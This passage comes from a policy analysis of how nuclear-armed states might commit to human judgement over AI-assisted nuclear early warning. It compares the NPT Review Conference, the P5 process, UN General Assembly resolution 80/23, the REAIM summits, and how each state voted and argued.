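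The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Global Enterprise to Strengthen Nonproliferation and Disarmament Joint Voluntary Commitments (JVCs)* (2021), a set of possible commitments, offers a template. Several of the commitments are in two columns, with a statement for the five nuclear-weapon states beside matching language for the other NPT parties. Where the five "affirm", for example, the conference might "welcome". A sponsor could use the same layout for nuclear warning, and the five would not have to accept instructions from the conference.

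One of those drafts contained the sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, followed by a promise to set up a working group on risk reduction. Another proposed a working group that would include military officials and identify actions other states might misinterpret. About three months later, the five leaders adopted the sentence about nuclear war but announced no working group. They may not have used NTI's text, but their choice fits the pattern of accepting a principle without setting up a way to apply it.

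The joint sentence is deliberately vaguer than the one for national reports, because five governments have to accept every word and each could dispute "independent evidence". "National measures" comes from the leaders' statement of 2022, so none of them could object to it as wording from outside the group. However, the vaguer sentence would let a state claim that an officer who only glanced at a label had judged the warning. The two forms would therefore work better together, with the declaration stating the principle and each national report explaining what the state does to meet it.

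Outsiders could learn of a breach only through a leak or an investigation after an accident. But a state that broke the promise would be breaking its word to four other nuclear powers. Their officials meet with its officials to discuss doctrine, and could ask what "judge" means in its warning centres. Alberque and colleagues similarly recommend using the P5 process to issue statements that establish norms on launch notices, partly to put pressure on China.

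### A duty to report a serious false alarm

A commitment could read, "If our warning systems falsely indicate a nuclear attack by another party and we convene our leaders or raise the alert level of our nuclear forces in response, we will notify that party as soon as we discover the error, whatever its cause."

The phrase "whatever its cause" closes the gap in Article 3 of the 1971 agreement by covering both a training scenario shown on a live screen and a model that classifies sunlight as missiles with high confidence. The condition about leaders and alert levels excludes the routine false signals that crews dismiss every week, which no military would agree to report.

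The United States and Russia could start on their own by adopting the sentence as an understanding under the 1971 agreement and sending the messages through their existing risk reduction centres. For all five states to adopt it, the P5 process would need unanimous agreement and a way to deliver the messages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest the American and Russian centres as a model for communication among all five. A Review Conference could encourage the arrangement but not run it.

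The United States and China may need the duty most, since Chinese crews are still learning to use a new warning system. The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) pointed out that these crews might mistake an American missile test for an attack. China is also the hardest government to persuade. It has refused a formal launch notification agreement with Washington, citing operational security and the risk of giving away intelligence. A report of its own false alarm would be more sensitive than notice of a test.

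A breach would be easier to detect under this commitment than under either declaration, though it might well stay secret. Other countries may notice bombers dispersing or submarines leaving port, and the American false alarm of 1979 reached the newspapers. But if a government convened its leaders for ten minutes and then stood down, probably no other country would know.

Such a report need only state that an alarm occurred and was false, not which sensor or program failed, which should answer the objection militaries would raise that it tells an enemy how to fool the system. They might also object that in a crisis the other side would take the message for a trick. That is possible, but the other side may already have seen the bombers move, and an explanation it doubts is probably better than none.

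The immediate use of the notice is to stop the other side from reacting to the alert, although it would arrive too late to stop the original alarm from misleading anyone. Over the years it could also give governments a record of how often warning systems fail, which they will need to decide how far to trust trained models. Judging by the BrahMos accident, though, this is the form of commitment governments are least likely to honour when doing so is embarrassing.

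### Does an uncheckable declaration change anything?

One objection to the two declarations is that a government could sign them without changing any computer or procedure. The non-targeting pledge supports this objection. It has lasted for 26 years partly because it requires so little, and no adversary would plan its defence around it. A declaration could even do harm if it let a government claim to have dealt with AI in nuclear warning after only describing it.

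The best reply is that declarations influence officials inside the government that makes them. Officials have to write and approve the requirements for a new warning system, and a military lawyer may have to say whether they fit national policy. If the government has told 190 other states that people examine independent evidence before an attack is reported as confirmed, an official who thinks the new system makes this impossible can cite that declaration instead of relying only on an opinion about good design.

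A declaration also gives outsiders grounds to ask questions. A British minister can refuse to discuss nuclear command and control in general, but refusing to say whether a published promise still holds is more awkward. The same applies to American officials appearing before Congress.

The pledge that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022 offers some evidence for the reply, because American officials have since repeated its language about informing decisions on nuclear use several times. Nobody has shown that the pledge changed the design of a warning system or the work of a crew. Any such change would probably be classified, so the reply is hard to prove or refute.

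A declaration would also have less force in Moscow and Beijing than in Washington, London or Paris. Russian and Chinese officials face little independent questioning at home, so the pressure would have to come from other governments, and Russia has resisted giving them a formal occasion to apply it. Western officials may reasonably ask why they should bind their own engineers more tightly than their rivals do. But a false alarm in an American warning centre is dangerous to Americans whatever the Russians do, and checking it properly gives Russia no advantage unless the check takes too much of the leader's time.

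How much a declaration can do depends heavily on its wording. Almost any warning system is compatible with "human control", so neither an official nor a member of parliament could show that one had broken that promise. A more specific promise can be checked. An engineer can tell from a screen design whether the officer has any evidence besides the software's own output, and can also see what the system does when nobody presses a button. Foreign governments can't make these checks because the systems are secret, but the people who build and operate them can.

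## Would another forum serve better?

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a text demanding human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons. Five months later, the 2026 NPT Review Conference dropped its own paragraph on human control. No state could veto the Assembly's text, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have produced wording that covers the information leaders receive, though Russia and China have stayed out. It is easier to produce a text in either forum than in the NPT setting, but harder to win the consent of the governments that run the warning systems.

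The table compares them with the Review Conference, the P5 process and the three-way dialogue announced in Shenzhen.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states taking part | Can one state block a text? | Does a text reach warning? | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT Review Conference | The five; North Korea's membership is disputed | Yes, in practice | No; the later 2026 drafts covered decisions on use, and the conference adopted none | Preparatory sessions from 2028, conference in 2031 |
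| P5 process | The five | Yes | No published text mentions AI | Private meetings under a French chair |
| General Assembly | All nine | No | Probably, through "command, control and communications systems" | Agenda item for autumn 2026; no duty to report |
| REAIM summits | United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the 2024 text | No, but any state can decline to endorse | Yes, through "informing" | Further summits |
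| US-China-Russia dialogue | Those three | Yes | No text yet | No published timetable |

### What the Assembly demanded

Mexico began consultations on its draft in July 2025 and submitted it that October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. None of the six has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. Mexico (2025) told the Assembly's First Committee that it feared a loss of human control over nuclear weapons and the growing tendency of algorithms to replace people.

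The final text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the first of four operative paragraphs, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

This is broader than a promise about the decision to launch. American doctrine lists detection, warning and attack assessment among the functions of these systems, so on that reading the demand applies to a model that classifies infrared signals. However, the Assembly did not define the term, and a government could argue that its satellites and radars supply data to the command system but are not part of it. The Assembly also did not define "control" or "oversight". An officer who sees only a software label arguably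 has oversight of the warning but little control over it.

In the second paragraph, the Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control over systems that use AI. It also urged them to affirm that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Most governments would say that this second affirmation does not cover warning systems, because a warning model does not choose to launch anything. An advocate could answer that an automated alert may set off the emergency conference at which a president decides.

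"Operationalizing" is the more useful word, because a state would have to explain how it applies the principle. The Assembly asked states to inform "relevant forums" voluntarily about their measures and how they implement them, without prejudice to national security. A line on warning in each NPT national report would answer that request. The Assembly also gave the NPT forums a continuing role, since the third paragraph lists meetings of treaty parties among the places for governments to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures.

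The preamble comes closest to describing a false alarm. In it, the Assembly expressed concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments", shorter response times, and AI systems that hallucinate or produce misleading outputs. It also took note of the French and British pledge on actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States had made the same pledge, but the Assembly cited only its narrower statement with China, and cited no Russian commitment.

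### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, along with North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, Pakistan and India, abstained.

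Russia argued in detail against the draft and urged other delegations to reject it. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the draft premature because states do not yet agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. He said any commitment made before they agree would be "speculative". He also objected to separating AI from the wider subject of strategic stability, and wanted the discussion held mainly among states with nuclear weapons.

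Russia is right that the terms are vague, but it does not always wait for agreed definitions. Four months later, it promised "decisive human involvement" in its national report without defining "decisive". Russia also refuses to adopt new risk-reduction measures in the P5 process, even though its preference for talks among nuclear-armed states would seem to favour that forum.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that the resolution gave too little weight to AI's potential benefits. This doesn't fully explain why they voted against it, because other states with the same complaint did not. Australia wanted more balance but supported the resolution as a "demand signal" for human control over nuclear use. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities.

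China's explanation was milder. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate found "commendable elements" in the draft but objected that it dwelt too much on the risks of military AI and touched on sensitive matters such as nuclear command and control. China also abstained in separate votes on the paragraph about AI's technical flaws and the paragraph that kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda. Since China regards command systems in general as too sensitive, it would probably be less willing to accept a text that names early warning than it was to accept the sentence in Lima.

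India said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). But India argued that AI might improve nuclear command and control, and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that Pakistan wanted the text to cover nuclear risks from AI beyond command systems, and complained that the text ignored differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose.

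Mennesson and Harjani infer from the opposition of four of the P5 that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations, and that these governments wanted to guard against them. This inference fits Russia's later conduct at the Review Conference. It is harder to show for the three Western states, which were already making the promise the Assembly quoted.

Russia, the United States and France did some of what the Assembly urged by addressing human control in their national reports. The reports were due for the Review Conference anyway, so the resolution may not have influenced them. Still, a government can apparently vote against such a request and then do part of it.

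### Follow-up at the United Nations

Mexico assured the committee that its draft would cost nothing and would create no new process. This made the resolution easier to support but left it with little follow-up. Switzerland voted in favour and then complained that the text did not explain concretely how the work should continue. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

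The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026. Sponsors could then propose a second resolution that named early warning, but an agenda item does not oblige any state to vote again or report on its systems. If delegates adopted a second text that autumn, its wording may already go further than the first. The United States is unlikely to welcome a yearly debate, because in 2025 it asked sponsors of the annual nuclear resolutions to bring them only every two or three years.

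Another 2025 resolution, on military AI in general, has more follow-up. It provides for three days of informal exchanges among states in Geneva in 2026 and a written summary for the First Committee, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A delegation could raise missile warning during those exchanges.

The committee approved that resolution by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, but the United States voted against it. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that Washington had supported a similar text a year earlier. This time it warned of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Washington was objecting to any UN role in governing AI, so better drafting on nuclear warning would probably not win its support in the Assembly. In the P5 process, it would deal with only four other governments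 and could veto anything it disliked.

### The REAIM summits

At a REAIM summit, a government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it, and the others go ahead. This helps explain how the Seoul Blueprint of September 2024 could include the phrase about "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Pakistan's endorsement is particularly useful because Pakistan rejects anything an NPT conference produces.

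The summits have since lost support. SIPRI notes that the organisers postponed the third one. When it met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The American refusal was the greater loss, because China had also declined in Seoul and the United States had done more than any other government to spread the wording about informing decisions. Russia also rejects REAIM, so a text on warning from these summits would probably lack the support of the three states with the largest nuclear arsenals.

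The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where Russia prefers to discuss military AI, are a poor fit because they are about weapons that select and attack targets, and software that labels a radar track does neither. Governments there did commit in November 2026 to developing rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT process

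India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan take no part in the P5 process and do not accept the NPT's authority over their weapons. Pakistan told the First Committee in October 2025 that the treaty was "inherently unequal and discriminatory" and that no conclusion of a Review Conference could bind Pakistan. India said it would not join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, the only status the treaty would allow it. Israel said that the NPT alone could not solve the Middle East's security problems.

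North Korea told the committee that its nuclear status was irreversible and written into its constitution. Sethi and Samudra report that its UN ambassador repeated at the 2026 Review Conference that this status would not change. All four also voted in 2025 against two paragraphs of an Egyptian-sponsored resolution on the Middle East, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Pakistan said it objected to the paragraphs' references to universal NPT membership.

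The nuclear-armed states outside the P5 have few warheads, but some of them would have very little time to assess an alarm. A ballistic missile can fly between India and Pakistan in well under ten minutes. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. "Automatically" may mean only that officers have standing orders, but a promise by the P5 would not change the law in either case.

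The gap also affects alarms in the five's own warning centres. China has to watch for missiles from India, and the United States for missiles from North Korea. A joint declaration that people will judge any warning of nuclear attack would apply whoever the suspected attacker was, but a duty to report false alarms to other parties would cover only alarms about those parties' missiles. China would have to tell Washington about an alarm that wrongly indicated American missiles, but would not have to report one that wrongly indicated Indian missiles.

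### Should the five move first?

The five have good reason not to wait for the others. They own more than nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, and the two largest forces have long been ready to launch on warning. When Australia supported Mexico's resolution, it said that the nuclear-weapon states are ultimately responsible for managing nuclear risks and have to be part of any future discussion.

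A negotiation among all nine nuclear-armed states would also have to deal with the disputes between India and Pakistan, Israel's refusal to confirm that it has nuclear weapons, and North Korea's status. The United States and its Asian allies would be reluctant to seat North Korea as an equal because that would look like accepting its arsenal. These problems could take years to settle and have little to do with whether a warning crew checks a second sensor.

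States can adopt a forum's wording without joining the forum. Pakistan did so in Seoul, when it endorsed language that three NPT nuclear-weapon states had first presented at a Review Conference. India's statement that humans will decide on nuclear use suggests that it could issue a national declaration too, though it would have to extend the statement to cover nuclear warning.

To make their sentence easier for other states to copy, the five should leave the NPT out of it and avoid the term "nuclear-weapon states", which under the treaty means only them. The General Assembly used that term when it urged states to publish their policies. India calls itself a nuclear-weapon state, but other governments could say that the request was addressed only to the five. The Assembly's demand for human control avoids this problem because it applies to the command systems of all nuclear weapons, regardless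 of who owns them.

A commitment by the P5 would still leave dangerous gaps, especially in South Asia. But it would not make a later agreement between India and Pakistan harder, and the two countries already have an arrangement outside the NPT to notify each other of ballistic missile tests.

### Risk reduction and disarmament

Many non-nuclear states worry that a promise to handle warnings carefully would make nuclear weapons seem safe enough to keep. The five could then present the promise as progress under Article VI while their arsenals stayed the same or grew. New Zealand raised a similar concern about another 2025 resolution, objecting to the phrase "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" because it implied that some nuclear rhetoric was responsible.

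The same dispute affected the drafts of the 2026 Review Conference. Sethi and Samudra report that the early drafts presented nuclear risk reduction as a step toward the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons, but the final draft called it "strategic risk reduction". The New Agenda Coalition said the change "opened the door for more conditionalities at the will of nuclear-weapon states". It feared that the five would put off disarmament until they judged relations among themselves stable, which might never happen.

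This suspicion is reasonable. At the same conference, the five were working to remove specific commitments on the number and role of their nuclear weapons. A declaration about warning would constrain them much less than any of those commitments, so they have an obvious interest in offering it instead.

Yet states that insist on disarmament have not rejected human control. Iran and Zimbabwe voted for Mexico's resolution but said that risk reduction cannot replace disarmament, and Zimbabwe added that its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition on disarmament during the consultations. Its delegate said the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". The next sponsor should take that complaint seriously, because the concessions disappointed a supporter and won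 no votes from nuclear-armed states.

The two aims can also support each other. Non-nuclear states would suffer from a war that began with a false alarm, and even successful disarmament talks would leave warning systems running for many years. Lower alert levels would make false alarms less dangerous and reduce the role of nuclear weapons, which is one of the New Agenda Coalition's goals.

The Assembly handled the problem by putting "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in three of its four operative paragraphs and affirming in the preamble that risk reduction is "not a substitute" for disarmament. A sponsor could attach both phrases to a commitment on warning. The three Western governments called a world without nuclear weapons their "ultimate goal" when they explained their votes, so they should be able to accept the first phrase. Russia might dispute the wording, since according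 to Sethi and Samudra, Russia changed "total elimination" to "ultimate and complete elimination" during the 2026 conference.

No non-nuclear state would take part in the P5 process to ask for either phrase. The five could leave both out of a joint declaration, but that would give other NPT parties good reason not to welcome the declaration.
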